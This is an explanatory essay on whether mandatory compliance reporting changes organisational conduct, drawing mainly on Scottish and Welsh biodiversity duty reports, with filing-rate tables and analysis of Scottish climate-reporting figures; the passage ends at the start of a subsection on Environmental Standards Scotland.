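# Does mandatory compliance reporting change how organisations meet a legal duty?

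## What a compliance report is and what it is meant to change

Under mandatory compliance reporting, the law gives an organisation a duty and requires it to publish an account of how it has met that duty. Governments apply this or similar requirements to public bodies, water suppliers, mines, factories and, more recently, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Mandatory reporting costs the state little and leaves organisations free to decide how to act. However, good reports are weak evidence that the requirement to report changed anything, because an organisation that would have done the work anyway can also write a report about it.

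Scotland is a useful case to think with, because there the duty and the report came in separate laws, seven years apart.

### The Scottish biodiversity duty

Section 1 of the *Nature Conservation (Scotland) Act 2004* obliges all public bodies and office-holders "to further the conservation of biodiversity", the variety of living things, in all their work, as far as they can while still doing that work properly. They must also have regard to the national biodiversity strategy and the 1992 UN Convention on Biological Diversity. According to the Act's official *Explanatory Notes*, bodies must comply but may have significant discretion over what action a given situation needs. The duty extends well beyond nature reserves. In one example from the notes, a public body considering buying products made from rainforest materials has to consider how the purchase would affect the rainforest's biodiversity.

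Section 1 sets no numerical targets or deadlines. A council that plants one hedge has furthered conservation, and one that plants ten has furthered it more, but the section sets no level below which a body has plainly done too little.

Section 36 of the *Wildlife and Natural Environment (Scotland) Act 2011*, in force from 1 January 2012, later added the reporting requirement to the older Act as section 2A. Each public body must now publish a biodiversity report on "the actions taken by the body in pursuance of its duty" within three years of its last report. The body chooses the report's form and how to publish it, and may include it in another document. The official notes headed *Reports on compliance with biodiversity duty* make clear that office-holders have the conservation duty but need not report on it. A body does not have to tell ministers that it has published its report, as the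 Scottish Government acknowledged in *Evaluation of the Compliance and Quality of Biodiversity Duty Reports 2015*. Section 2A contains no penalty for a report that is late, missing or wrong.

When the 2011 law passed, the Scottish Wildlife Trust, a conservation charity, welcomed it as requiring public bodies to report their "compliance or otherwise". The enacted wording is narrower and covers only actions taken. A body that did very little can publish a very short list, and the section does not require it to describe what it left undone.

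A substantive duty is a legal obligation to act or to reach a standard, such as furthering the conservation of biodiversity. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to publish or submit information, with or without an accompanying substantive duty. A compliance report is an organisation's own account of how it has met a substantive duty. Scotland introduced the two duties separately, but in Wales, section 6 of the Environment (Wales) Act 2016 combines a duty to seek to maintain and enhance biodiversity with a duty to report every three years on how the authority has met it. Most Welsh authorities, unlike Scottish ones, must also publish a plan beforehand and review it in the light of the report, so readers can compare what an authority planned with what it reports.

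The purpose of the Scottish reports has never been very clear. According to the Scottish Government's evaluation, the 2004 duty would help ensure that public bodies consider biodiversity in their everyday activities, while the 2011 Act would ensure that they publish information about it. On that account, reporting was meant to make activity visible. But by 2018 a parliamentary committee was inviting evidence on whether the requirement to report leads to effective action for biodiversity, in the inquiry behind the Scottish Parliament's *Post-legislative Scrutiny* report on the two duties. Ngai, Jones and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the system for a government-backed research centre in *Climate adaptation and Biodiversity Duty Reporting in Scotland*. They found both public bodies and policy makers confused about whether the reports should track progress against national strategy or simply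 record everything done, and judged that the current process does neither fully.

The law is now changing. Gillian Martin, the minister responsible, told the Scottish Parliament's *Rural Affairs and Islands Committee* (2025) that she wanted reporting to be simpler and "more meaningful", and that bodies with almost nothing to contribute, such as the national smart ticketing advisory board, could drop out of it. The Scottish Parliament's *Delegated powers in the Natural Environment (Scotland) Bill* says that some of the bodies have no land or buildings. Under the *Natural Environment (Scotland) Act 2026*, only the bodies and office-holders that ministers specify will have to report, and ministers will be able to prescribe information that a report must include. The core wording, which requires a report on actions taken, stays the same. A separate section of the Act provides for measurable national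 targets on habitats and species, and public bodies will have to consider how best to contribute to them. In July, Martin (2026) sent two committees a letter headed *Natural Environment (Scotland) Act 2026*, which listed the provisions due to start in October 2026. Neither change was on the list. Guidance from NatureScot, the national nature agency, in *Biodiversity Duty* still gives 1 January 2027 as the date for every public body's next report.

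### Three kinds of mandatory report

The Scottish document is a narrative compliance report, in which the organisation writes about itself, mostly in words, and chooses what to include. Ngai and colleagues found reports that varied widely in format and length, had no common metrics, and were hard to combine or compare.

Breach disclosure, by contrast, is the mandatory publication of an organisation's recorded violations of a legal standard. In the United States, a community water supplier must send its customers a yearly report that includes any violation of the drinking-water rules. Such reporting is only possible where the law sets a definite standard and someone tests whether organisations meet it. The Scottish biodiversity duty sets no such standard, so a breach report under it would contain almost nothing.

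Outcome disclosure is the mandatory publication of a measured result, whether or not a legal limit applies to it. The standard example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, introduced in 1988. Industrial facilities report the quantities of listed chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. A factory can report large releases without breaking the law.

An outcome figure takes away most of the freedom that a narrative report gives its author to choose what to discuss, but it can still mislead. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001), a review of the early American experience, describes two problems. Pounds of chemical released do not measure danger, so readers without information on hazard may blame the wrong facility. A company can also improve its figure by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier,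 even though the pollution continues.

### Three things that "it works" can mean

People who say that a reporting law works may mean that organisations file the reports, that organisations behave differently, or that the outcome the law is meant to improve has improved. One of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a small port authority has a grass bank behind its car park. Its first report lists "wildflower area maintained", which is true because the groundsman stopped mowing one corner years ago, when the mower kept sliding down it. The authority has filed a report without changing its conduct. Three years later, the manager who has to write the next report is embarrassed by how thin the last one was, so she has the whole bank left uncut until August. The authority's conduct has now changed, but the soil is too rich, coarse grass smothers the flowers, and a survey finds no more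 bees than before. In the third cycle, a neighbouring farm gives up a pesticide and the bees return. The authority puts the bees on the cover of its report, although its own conduct did not cause the improvement.

Each of the three needs its own measure. The filing rate is the share of organisations under a reporting duty that produce the required report. In Scotland it was 55% for 2021–23, according to Ngai and colleagues. The conduct effect is the change in what an organisation does that would not have happened without the reporting duty. In the port authority's case, only the uncut bank counts, because the mower had determined how the corner was kept long before the duty applied.

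Results come a step after actions, and reports about actions are a poor way to measure them. Ngai and colleagues recorded whether each of 31 Scottish reports contained relevant plans or actions, but did not try to assess performance or outcomes. Scottish Environment LINK's *Action 31.3*, a progress update of May 2026, similarly says that nationally, public bodies report activity but ecological outcomes are not yet measured consistently.

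A conduct effect can also be negative. Roseanna Cunningham, then the environment minister, warned the 2018 inquiry that putting resources into recording and reporting biological data might detract from conservation work. Cohen describes a subtler case, in which a company emits a trace of a carcinogen and a great deal of an ozone-depleting gas. If a new disclosure scheme covers only the carcinogen, the company may delay its work on the gas to deal with the emissions the public can see reported. The scheme would then have changed the company's conduct on the chemical it covers, but the overall result may be worse.

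### How a report could change conduct

Publishing a compliance report can lead to lower emissions or newly planted hedges only through some intermediate step. There are at least five possible mechanisms.

- Attention inside the organisation may rise, because somebody has to collect the facts and get a senior colleague to approve them, and in the process both notice what is missing.
- Outside readers, such as residents, customers, investors or campaigners, may apply pressure over what they find.
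- Managers may compare their organisation with its peers and dislike where it stands.
- A regulator may use the reports to decide whom to inspect, which raises the risk for the worst performers.
- Where the law punishes false statements, the person who signs the report has a reason to make sure that its claims are true, if necessary by changing the facts.

Cohen finds signs of several of these around the Toxics Release Inventory. States with more members of environmental groups saw larger reductions, which fits with outside pressure having an effect. Corporate environmental managers also told him that they watch competitors' disclosures closely to see which companies are ahead or behind. He lists targeted enforcement among the possible consequences of a bad figure.

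Cohen argues that even when emissions fall, it matters which route led to the fall, because nobody can repeat a success in another programme without knowing how it came about. For example, share prices tend to drop after news of a spill or a prosecution. This may be because bad publicity hurts a firm's reputation, in which case a government that wants better behaviour should publicise more bad news. But several of the studies he reviews suggest that investors were only pricing in the expected fines and clean-up costs. If so, publicity with no fine behind it would move share prices much less, and a law that copied the publicity but left out the fines would achieve less than its sponsors hoped. Cohen regarded the question as unsettled.

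The Scottish design looks weak on the same test. Outside pressure depends on people reading the reports, but Ngai and colleagues describe reports that appear at different times and in varying formats, with no central submission route. Comparison needs common measures, which the reports lack. Enforcement is difficult because the substantive duty has no threshold and section 2A creates no liability for a false report. Attention inside the organisation is the only route that the law does not make harder. It may work well, but it depends on somebody there being willing to take notice.

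### How anyone could tell

A conduct effect is the difference between what organisations did and what they would have done without the reporting duty. Researchers can't observe the second, so they have to estimate it. Most of the stronger evidence on reporting laws relies on two methods for doing this.

A before-and-after comparison measures the same organisations before and after the duty began. But budgets grow, public opinion shifts and new strategies come out over the same period, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the report. A control group is a set of similar organisations that the duty does not cover. They experience the same changes in budgets and public opinion, so their results are a guide to what would have happened without the duty. But if organisations chose for themselves whether to report, the keen ones will have chosen to, so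 the two groups were different from the start. A difference between reporters and non-reporters that existed before the reporting is called a selection effect.

The two devices work best together. Suppose that a group of bodies under a new reporting duty manage on average 10 hectares for wildlife before it begins and 16 hectares afterwards, while a control group goes from 9 to 13 over the same years. The before-and-after comparison alone gives an effect of 6 hectares. Comparing the two groups only at the end gives 3. Taking the change in the first group and subtracting the change in the control group gives

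(16 − 10) − (13 − 9) = 2 hectares,

which is the most believable of the three, because it removes both the general upward drift and the head start. It still rests on an assumption, namely that without the duty the two groups would have grown by the same amount. Researchers cannot check that directly. What they can do is look at whether the groups were moving in step in the years before.

Scotland's reporting duty is hard to evaluate with either a control group or a before-and-after comparison. The duty fell on all existing public bodies on the same day, so no Scottish council was without it. Bodies that failed to file are not a control group, because they were also under the duty and selected themselves by not filing. Office-holders had the substantive duty without the reporting duty, which makes them closer to a control group in principle, but a single commissioner is not comparable to a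 council with parks and road verges. The reports also contain no baseline, because they began only with the duty. Unsurprisingly, Ngai and colleagues, who also looked at comparable schemes elsewhere in the UK and abroad, found limited evaluative evidence on whether this kind of public-sector reporting is effective.

The 2026 Act may eventually improve the evidence a little. Once ministers specify who must report, some bodies will still have the conservation duty but no longer have to report on it, and a researcher could check whether they then do less to meet it. Unfortunately, ministers intend to exempt the bodies with the least to contribute, where a difference would be hardest to see.

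## Whether organisations file the reports at all

A reporting duty can do little to change how an organisation behaves if it never writes the report. Reports are fairly easy to count, and Scotland and Wales have each done so more than once. The counts are less exact than they look because neither country's law fully lists the bodies it covers, so nobody is quite sure how many reports there should be.

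### Four rounds in Scotland

Ngai and colleagues give the filing rate for each round so far: 44% for the first, which ended in 2014, then 46% for 2015–17, 61% for 2018–20 and 55% for 2021–23.

In 2016, researchers working for the Scottish Government searched for reports online and surveyed all 139 public bodies they believed had existed during the reporting round. They found that 61 had produced something that met the duty and 35 had not. The other 43 did not answer the survey and had nothing online, but some of them may still have reported, because the law does not require online publication. The reporting rate was therefore at least 44%. It would be 75% if all 43 had reported, which is very unlikely. The count was generous in one respect, because it included sustainability reports that met the duty by accident. Four bodies had published something that met the duty even though they answered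 "no" or "don't know" when the survey asked whether they had reported.

Roseanna Cunningham told the Scottish Parliament's inquiry in June 2018 that 41% of bodies had reported in the second round, but the later table has 46%. If the number of bodies was still near 139, the difference is only about seven reports. Late filing is the most likely explanation. The deadline had passed only that January, and the government accepted late reports. Cunningham hoped that the rate would exceed that of the first round by the end of the year, and it eventually did. Slow handling may also have contributed. Dundee City Council sent in its report in December 2017, but the government acknowledged receiving it only when the council asked, and the report was still missing from the national nature agency's website at the end of May.

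The jump to 61% came in the round after the inquiry. Cunningham had promised to write to public bodies, reminding them that the deadline had passed and that Parliament had taken an interest in how few had complied. The letter may have raised the rate, but so may the clearer guidance bodies had by then, with separate templates for different sizes and functions. Nobody seems to have studied why the rate rose or why it then fell back.

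The overall rate also hides large differences between types of body. Ngai and colleagues give these figures for 2021–23:

| Type of body | Under the duty | Reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities | 32 | 26 | 81% |
| Public corporations, such as Scottish Water | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Non-ministerial offices, such as Food Standards Scotland | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Executive non-departmental bodies, such as the national park authorities | 45 | 28 | 62% |
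| Parliamentary commissioners and ombudsmen | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Executive agencies, such as Transport Scotland | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Advisory non-departmental bodies, such as the Scottish Law Commission | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other significant bodies, such as Police Scotland | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Health bodies | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| All of the above | 157 | 85 | 54% |

The last row totals the rows above it and comes to 54%. Ngai and colleagues give 55% for the round and do not explain the difference, which amounts to about one report. The count of 157 bodies is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 2016 researchers used a count of 139, and some of the commissioners in the table may be office-holders, to whom the reporting duty does not apply. A change of a few percentage points between rounds could therefore come partly from a change in which bodies were on the list.

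Health bodies lower the overall reporting rate considerably. Without them, 82 of 134 bodies (61%) reported. Advisory bodies, including the Scottish Fuel Poverty Advisory Panel, filed at about three times the rate of health bodies. This does not fit the common explanation that bodies don't file because they have no land and therefore nothing to report about nature. Hospitals have grounds, while a small advisory panel may have no land at all.

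### Wales and England

In Wales, most authorities have to publish both a plan and a report. The Welsh Government's *Evaluation of implementation of the section 6 biodiversity duty*, which consultants carried out in 2021 after the first round, covered 110 authorities. The consultants counted an authority as complying if it had prepared at least one of the two documents, and 62 (56%) had. This was lenient, since only 26 (24%) had prepared both. Another 38 did not respond, and the consultants warned that the authorities that did engage with them tended to be those that had made the most progress.

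Audit Wales's *The Biodiversity and Resilience of Ecosystems Duty* (2025) examined 53 authorities more than eight years after the duty took effect, when two reporting deadlines had passed. Thirteen had no biodiversity plan and another 13 had one but had not published it, so 26 of the 53 (49%) had not done what the law required. Fourteen (26%) had never published a report. The auditors left out some 730 town and community councils, most of which have few staff, so the figures probably overstate compliance across Wales.

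The Welsh figure of 26% is not directly comparable with the 45% of Scottish bodies that did not file in 2021–23. The Welsh figure counts an authority as having reported even if it did so only once, in 2019, while the Scottish figure covers a single round. A fairer comparison uses the 34 Welsh authorities (64%) whose latest report dated from 2022 or later. That is somewhat above the Scottish filing rate of 55%, but the Welsh group was chosen partly because the duty clearly applied to it. The pattern by type of body is similar in the two countries. In Wales, 20 of 28 local government bodies had published a plan, compared with 4 of 12 health bodies and 3 of 13 central government bodies.

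The Welsh Government was one of the central government bodies without a plan of its own. According to the 2021 evaluation, the planning requirement applies to every authority except "a Minister of the Crown or government department", and officials had apparently thought this exemption covered them. They accepted that it did not only after the auditors explained their different reading of the Act. The government had published a report in 2022, but the report did not follow the template the government had issued to everyone else, and it left out the government's purchasing and the management of its own land and buildings.

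The government has since caught up, at least formally. It published its third-round report, *Section 6 biodiversity and resilience of ecosystems duty* (2025), on 22 December 2025, nine days before the deadline. It has also designated its *Nature Recovery Action Plan* (2026) as the Welsh Ministers' plan under section 6. Audit Wales had not accepted the previous action plan as such because it was not specific to the government's own actions. The new plan is still a national framework, but it also includes how the ministers intend to meet their own duty. In March 2025 Audit Wales noted that the government had neither published the 2021 evaluation nor formally responded to it. The government has now done both, and in its response it proposes to publish a list of the authorities covered, which the consultants had asked for.

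Third-round reports from the other authorities were also due by the end of 2025. Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, published his *Section 6 Biodiversity Report* (2025) that December. He repeated that nearly half of authorities had not complied with the planning requirement and promised to keep challenging them. The partnership that supports authorities with the duty lists second-round reports on its page *Biodiversity Duty Reporting*, but there seems to be no count of third-round reports yet.

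There is less evidence from England so far. The Environment Act 2021 strengthened the English biodiversity duty and required councils to report, with the first reports due in early 2026. No national count of these reports seems to be available either. One policy maker told Ngai and colleagues that the mandatory items in English reports make "a significant difference" because they provide a structure. This comment is about the content of the reports and does not show that more councils file them.

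### The reasons bodies give

In the 2016 Scottish survey, the most common reason for not reporting was that bodies did not know they had to. Of the 81 bodies that answered, 38 had not reported or did not know whether they had, and 26 of those 38 gave this reason. Eleven of the 26 gave no other reason. The researchers assumed that these eleven would have reported if told, which would have raised the reporting rate among respondents from 53% to 67%.

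This now looks optimistic, because the national rate rose by only two points in the next round. The survey had gone to all 139 bodies, and according to Cunningham the government writes to every public body before the deadline, so knowing about the duty is evidently not enough to make bodies report. Other common reasons for not reporting were having no action to report and having no biodiversity officer or other expert. One respondent said its city-centre office had no outside space except a car park. Only two bodies named budgets as a main reason.

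Ten years later, the complaints were more about what happened after filing. Ngai and colleagues interviewed representatives of 19 public bodies, most of whom regarded the report as a "tick-box" exercise. Someone at an executive non-departmental body saw "absolutely no purpose to it", because nobody told them whether it had been read. Another interviewee, from a body of the same type that had not filed a report, thought that a question from the government about it would have helped colleagues argue internally for the resources to write one. Bodies wanted to know where they were weak, how they compared with others and what their combined work achieved nationally. Smaller ones wanted an exemption because they lacked the staff to write a report and had little influence on nature.

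Ngai and colleagues conclude that the lack of feedback is a main reason for the low filing rate. The evidence for this is limited because 15 of the 19 bodies had filed in the latest round, so most of the testimony about why bodies don't file came from bodies that had recently done so. Ngai and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

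The timing also makes it harder to attribute low reporting to a lack of feedback. The recorded reporting rate was only 44% in the first round, when no body had a previous biodiversity report that could have gone unanswered. Respondents were already asking for feedback in 2016, and the rate later rose to 61% without any regular system for providing it. Lack of feedback better explains why some bodies report once or twice and then stop. Three of the bodies interviewed had done that, and a fourth had never reported.

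In Wales, authorities told the 2021 consultants that they had been unaware of the requirement, lacked time and staff, or were waiting for formal approval, which the pandemic had often delayed. The government made this worse by issuing its first detailed reporting guidance on 8 November 2019, less than eight weeks before the first deadline. Many of its contact details for authorities were missing or out of date, so some reminders can't have reached anyone.

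Uncertainty about who is covered affects reporting more directly in Wales, because a body that believes it is exempt has no reason to start reporting. Audit Wales found five central government bodies that thought the duty did not apply to them. Four of them were also missing from the list that the Welsh Government keeps for its own use. The government held that authorities should work out for themselves whether they are covered, with advice if they ask for it.

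Welsh authorities face no consequences for failing to comply, and some told the auditors that they would give the duty higher priority if there were any. The government had considered fines but decided that they would be counterproductive. It has also made little use of milder pressure. The Act does not require authorities to send in their plans and reports. The government's guidance asks them to, and it wrote to them in 2022 to repeat the request, but officials confirmed that they do not follow up with authorities that don't.

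### A duty on which every listed body reports

Scotland has a second reporting duty that makes these explanations easier to assess. Under its climate change legislation, about 186 listed public bodies have to report every year on how they are meeting their duties to cut emissions and adapt to a changing climate, and all of them do. Cunningham told the 2018 inquiry that the rate was already 100%, although there were no sanctions for failing to report. The two systems compare as follows:

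| Feature | Biodiversity reports | Climate change reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every public body, with no statutory list | Bodies named in a 2015 order |
| Form | Optional templates, or the body's own format | One fixed form, at first a spreadsheet |
| Content | Mostly words, without common measures | Includes required figures |
| Submission | No central route | Central online portal |
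| Deadline | Within three years of the body's last report | 30 November each year |
| Support | Written guidance, with little training | A support network with guidance and named reporting leads |
| Review | No routine feedback or national analysis | The network reviews reports and publishes an analysis |
| Penalty for not filing | None | None |
| Filing rate | 55% in 2021–23 | 100% |

According to Ngai and colleagues, a body may publish its biodiversity report at any point in its three-year cycle. They call the 1 January deadline a misconception, but the parliamentary committee treated it as the statutory date in 2018, and many bodies still work towards the end of December. Each deadline runs from the last report, so a council that publishes a year late also postpones its next deadline by a year. This makes it hard for anyone, including the council, to tell on a given day who is overdue,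 whereas anyone with the list can tell on 1 December who is overdue with a climate report.

The comparison does show that a public body will file without the threat of a penalty. So when bodies complain that there are no consequences, they may mean something much milder than a fine. It may be enough for a minister or an official to notice a missing report and ask about it, which is easy when there is a list of the bodies that must report, a single portal and a fixed date. To spot a missing biodiversity report, the government would have to decide whether the body was covered, search the body's website and work out when its last report came out.

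The comparison also makes lack of staff a weaker excuse, at least for the larger bodies. Councils and health boards are on the climate list and complete a climate report every year. NHS Ayrshire and Arran suggested to the 2018 inquiry that the biodiversity deadline should move to match the climate one. A health board that can produce three climate reports in three years could presumably produce one biodiversity report in the same period, if somebody senior wanted it. The climate report may use up the time of the only person who could write the biodiversity report, but that doesn't explain why the climate report comes first.

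It is harder to say which feature of the climate system matters most. The two systems differ in almost every row of the table, and all the listed bodies are subject to every one of those differences, so their effects can't be separated. Bodies may file because the form is fixed, because they are on the list, or because people who report every year don't forget how. The two duties also cover different subjects. Every organisation with a heated building has energy bills to enter in a climate report, whereas some struggle to find anything to say about wildlife. Climate has also had more political attention. Several Welsh authorities told Audit Wales that the nature emergency gets less national attention than the climate emergency, and the same may be true in Scotland.

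The lists differ in another way that favours the climate figure. The 2015 order covers bodies that the Scottish Government regarded as "major players", while the biodiversity duty also applies to tiny advisory panels. Leaving out the small bodies would explain some of the difference for the public sector as a whole, but hardly any of it for health boards. A gap remains when the comparison is limited to the same kinds of body. Councils filed 81% of their biodiversity reports in 2021–23, and health bodies only 13%.

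Templates and reminders look insufficient without the other features. Scotland and Wales have both issued templates for biodiversity reports, but bodies do not have to use them. Of the 30 Welsh authorities that had reported and answered the question, only 13 said they had used the template. Reminders also seem to do little when nobody follows them up, judging from the small rise in Scotland's second round and the Welsh letter of 2022. These cases provide little evidence about compulsory forms, or about reminders from someone who knows exactly which bodies are late.

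The list of reporting bodies that ministers will draw up under the *Natural Environment (Scotland) Act 2026* could help separate the effects of these features a little more. If the list is introduced without the portal, the feedback and the published analysis, the next round or two of reporting would give some indication of what a list can do alone. The overall filing rate would be a poor guide to this, because it will rise automatically if ministers exempt the bodies least likely to file. For example, if the duty in 2021–23 had covered only the four types of body with the highest filing rates, 64 out of 91 bodies would have reported. The rate would have been 70% instead of 54%, with no additional reports.

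## What changed inside public bodies that reported

The most direct evidence of how biodiversity planning and reporting affect public bodies internally comes from Wales. In a 2021 evaluation for the Welsh Government, consultants asked authorities what had changed, read their plans and reports, and rated how much difference the duty had made. They concluded that both awareness of biodiversity and its influence on decisions and services had grown, but that awareness had grown more.

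### How the Welsh evaluators worked

The evaluators had about three months, from April to June 2021. They sent a survey to every authority on the government's list and received 52 responses. They also obtained plans or reports from 58 authorities. They had planned 40 interviews but spoke to 31 people from 29 authorities. Altogether, 72 of the 110 authorities contributed evidence, and these were mostly the more advanced ones.

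The evaluators wanted to interview chief executives and chairs, who are ultimately responsible for the duty, but managed only one such interview. The others passed the request down to staff such as ecologists, policy officers and estates managers, which the evaluators reasonably treated as a finding in itself. Most interviewees had helped to draft the plan or report, so much of the evidence on whether the duty changed the organisation comes from the people whose job was to bring about that change.

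The survey asked which changes had resulted from complying with the duty:

| Change | Authorities reporting it |
|---|---|
| Better awareness of biodiversity | 31 |
| Greater understanding of biodiversity | 25 |
| More consideration in decision-making | 23 |
| Greater commitment to reversing the decline in biodiversity | 22 |
| Biodiversity more embedded across the organisation | 20 |
| More consideration in service delivery | 18 |
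| Some other change | 5 |

Of 52 respondents, 60% noted a change in awareness and 35% a change in service delivery. This order is plausible because an authority can raise awareness by circulating a document, whereas changing a service requires somebody to do their job differently.

The question favoured positive answers, however. It went only to authorities that said they had published a plan or report, and every change it listed was an improvement. It had no "no change" option, so respondents who had seen no difference could only leave the list blank. Because of the filter, probably fewer than 52 people saw the question, so the percentages among them may be higher than the ones above.

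Other survey answers were more positive than the interviews. Of the 52 respondents, 48 said that their organisation had made at least some progress with the duty, but when the evaluators asked interviewees what that progress was, the main achievement they named was preparing the plan or report. Forty-eight respondents also said that senior levels of their organisation took biodiversity into account to at least some extent, but several interviewees said that it was not a high priority at those levels.

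### The ratings of the duty's impact

The evaluators also made their own assessment of the 58 authorities whose documents they had. They rated 31 green, meaning they could demonstrate a significant positive impact from complying with the duty, 22 amber, for some impact, and 4 red, for none. These ratings add up to 57, although the printed total is 58. Some amber authorities were already active on biodiversity before the duty, so it had less to change.

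About half of the rated authorities appeared to have changed significantly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the evaluators based the ratings on what the authorities had written about themselves, with no measurements from before the duty and no comparison group. For 19 of the 58, they had only a plan of what the authority intended to do. An authority that described its work well could probably get a better rating than one that had done better work but described it badly.

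The ratings also leave out authorities with no document to read. Of all 110 authorities in scope, 31 (28%) were rated green, meaning there was documented evidence of a significant impact. The true share could be higher, since an authority can change without writing it down, but this seems unlikely to be true of many of the authorities that never replied to the evaluators.

The ratings also can't show how much of the change came from having to report and how much from the substantive duty, even if every green rating is right. "The duty" here means all of section 6, including the planning and reporting requirements, and the evaluators asked about the effect of complying with it as a whole.

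### What officers said had changed

Interviewees said the duty made a difference mainly because it was a legal requirement. This gave biodiversity officers a "hook" for conversations with colleagues who had other priorities. One said that their comments were "no longer just seen as observations", and another had used the duty to argue for more funding. Several councils said that planners now considered biodiversity earlier, when they could still influence the final decision. One council had placed an ecologist in its engineering design team because of the duty.

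Most of these changes could presumably happen without a report. An officer can cite section 6 in a meeting whether or not anyone reports on it three years later. The planning examples may also be partly due to a letter the Welsh Government's Chief Planner had sent to every council about applying the duty to planning decisions. Some councils gave the letter part of the credit.

Other changes came from writing the plan. Organisations with a lot of land said it made them take stock of what they had. Some identified new species or rediscovered forgotten pockets of land, which they then began to manage for wildlife. Bangor University found that writing its plan brought together information on all the protected species, habitats and sites it was responsible for. These are persuasive examples of how paying attention can lead to action, but they concern the plan rather than the report.

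The clearest evidence for the effect of reporting itself is more modest. Interviewees said awareness had increased simply because somebody had to prepare a report and get it approved. One council's biodiversity officer noticed more departments asking for advice. At Wrexham Glyndŵr University, reporting on progress had become part of every workstream, and the university attributed specific projects to the duty, including a trail of planters for pollinators through the town centre.

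At least four of the authorities interviewed had a new biodiversity or sustainability officer, and in two of them the duty had contributed to the decision to create the post. These posts may matter more than most of the other changes, because the evaluators found that having the right people in place was what most helped authorities comply. Their effects can also extend well beyond the next report.

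The most common practical change was to mow less often and manage the grass for pollinators. The evaluators called this a quick win because it can also save money, which makes it easy to justify to whoever controls the budget. The potential saving also makes the change hard to attribute to section 6, since a council with a shrinking budget has a reason to mow less anyway. Councils do get complaints, though, from residents who find the verges untidy.

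Fire services provided some of the more specific examples. South Wales Fire and Rescue Service put wellbeing gardens on all its sites, with features such as bird boxes and bug hotels. Mid and West Wales Fire and Rescue Service identified its use of firefighting foam as its most damaging activity for wildlife and was looking for a replacement. The foam example is more interesting because it involved the service's core work rather than an addition to its grounds.

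Few of these examples include measured results. The Isle of Anglesey County Council used planning conditions to require more than 100 nesting boxes for swifts in new developments, but had not yet checked how many the developers had installed. Bodies in rented offices could do less, and many of their actions, such as using recycled paper, might not directly affect biodiversity in Wales.

The evaluators found "very little evidence" in the interviews that authorities were showing greater commitment to reversing the decline in biodiversity, although 22 survey respondents had ticked that change. The interviews probably deserve more weight, because interviewees have to give an example, while survey respondents only have to tick a box. One exception was a regulated body that had promised a 10% net gain in biodiversity wherever its work caused unavoidable damage, and described this as the most significant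 change across its business.

Some authorities had also written biodiversity into purchasing policies or impact assessments. But the evaluators found little evidence that any had made it part of everything they did, apart from organisations such as national parks, for which conservation was already a core purpose.

Many authorities had received no feedback on their reports, and some had not even received an acknowledgement. One interviewee contrasted this with a separate Welsh duty on councils concerning children's play. Councils initially submitted annual plans and heard nothing. After they complained, the government appointed an officer to work with them and respond to the plans, and the interviewee said both the plans and the action improved. This is one person's account, but the councils were already submitting plans when the feedback began, so submitting plans can't alone explain the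 improvement.

### Ten years of Scottish climate reports

The Welsh evidence is mostly about what people noticed. Scotland's climate change reports contain required figures, which make it possible to look at results too. The Sustainable Scotland Network, which supports the reporting bodies, published its *Public Bodies Climate Change Duties Reporting Analysis Report 2024/25* in July 2026. The report covers the ten years since mandatory reporting began.

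The figures divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what an organisation emits directly, for example from its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 is mainly what power stations emit to generate the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and from staff travelling to work. The main changes between 2015/16 and 2024/25 were as follows:

| Measure | Change |
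|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined | −36% |
| Scope 1 emissions | −5% |
| Scope 2 emissions | −63% |
| Grid electricity used | −15% |
| Emissions per unit of grid electricity | −55% |
| Natural gas used | −8% |
| Emissions from vehicle fleets | +8% |

A fall of 36% would be an impressive result for a reporting duty, but most of it came from the electricity grid. Emissions from electricity are the amount used multiplied by the emissions per unit. Public bodies used 85% as much electricity as ten years earlier, and each unit caused 45% as much emission, so

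0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.38,

which is a fall of about 62%. If the grid had stayed as it was in 2015/16, the fall would have been only 15%.

The same adjustment can be made to the combined figure. The percentages in the table imply that Scope 2 made up about 53% of the combined total in 2015/16. With an unchanged grid, the combined fall would have been roughly

(0.47 × 5%) + (0.53 × 15%) ≈ 10%.

This remaining 10% also doesn't measure how much reporting changed conduct, because there is no control group. The Sustainable Scotland Network attributes the lower electricity use to public bodies' efficiency measures and solar panels, and the lower gas use partly to warmer winters and partly to bodies giving up buildings and decarbonising the ones they kept. Bodies would have made some of those decisions without reporting. But energy use might also have risen without the duty, in which case 10% would understate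 its effect.

Public bodies also have to list the emissions they saved through specific projects in the year. These savings came to 71,119 tonnes in 2024/25, about 2.4% of the 3 million tonnes they reported emitting. Waste projects provided 43% of the savings, mainly because new plants had opened that burn waste for energy. The plants were a response to a ban on sending biodegradable municipal waste to landfill, so the largest group of savings was largely due to a law other than the reporting duty.

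Reporting has had a much more obvious effect on what bodies measure. Only one body reported emissions from its purchasing in 2015/16, compared with 75 in 2024/25. The number reporting commuting emissions rose from 3 to 46. Reported commuting emissions rose to 15 times their starting level, largely because far more bodies were counting them. Reported waste emissions fell by 45% in the latest year because more councils left municipal waste out of their totals and the official conversion factors changed. Neither figure is reliable evidence of a change in conduct.

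So far, the documents have improved faster than the action. All health boards and councils have done some form of climate risk assessment, most of them at one of the two highest levels of maturity. According to the network, these assessments do not appear to lead to action in the health service. Across all bodies, 42% gave limited or no evidence that their spending plans took account of their emissions targets. Better measurement may still lead to action later, since an organisation can't easily manage emissions it hasn't estimated.

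Progress towards the targets is mixed. Public bodies reported 562 targets, but only 258 had a deadline or fixed period that allowed the network to judge progress. Of those, 106 (41%) were behind, including 11 of the 16 for vehicle fleets. These shortfalls are at least visible in the published reports.

### What happened to the climate reports

Until recently, almost nobody in government was looking for changes inside the public bodies that reported. Environmental Standards Scotland is an independent body set up after the UK left the European Union to check how public authorities comply with environmental law and how well that law works. Its report *An investigation into the effectiveness of the systems in place* (2023) examined how councils were supported and held to account over their climate duties.

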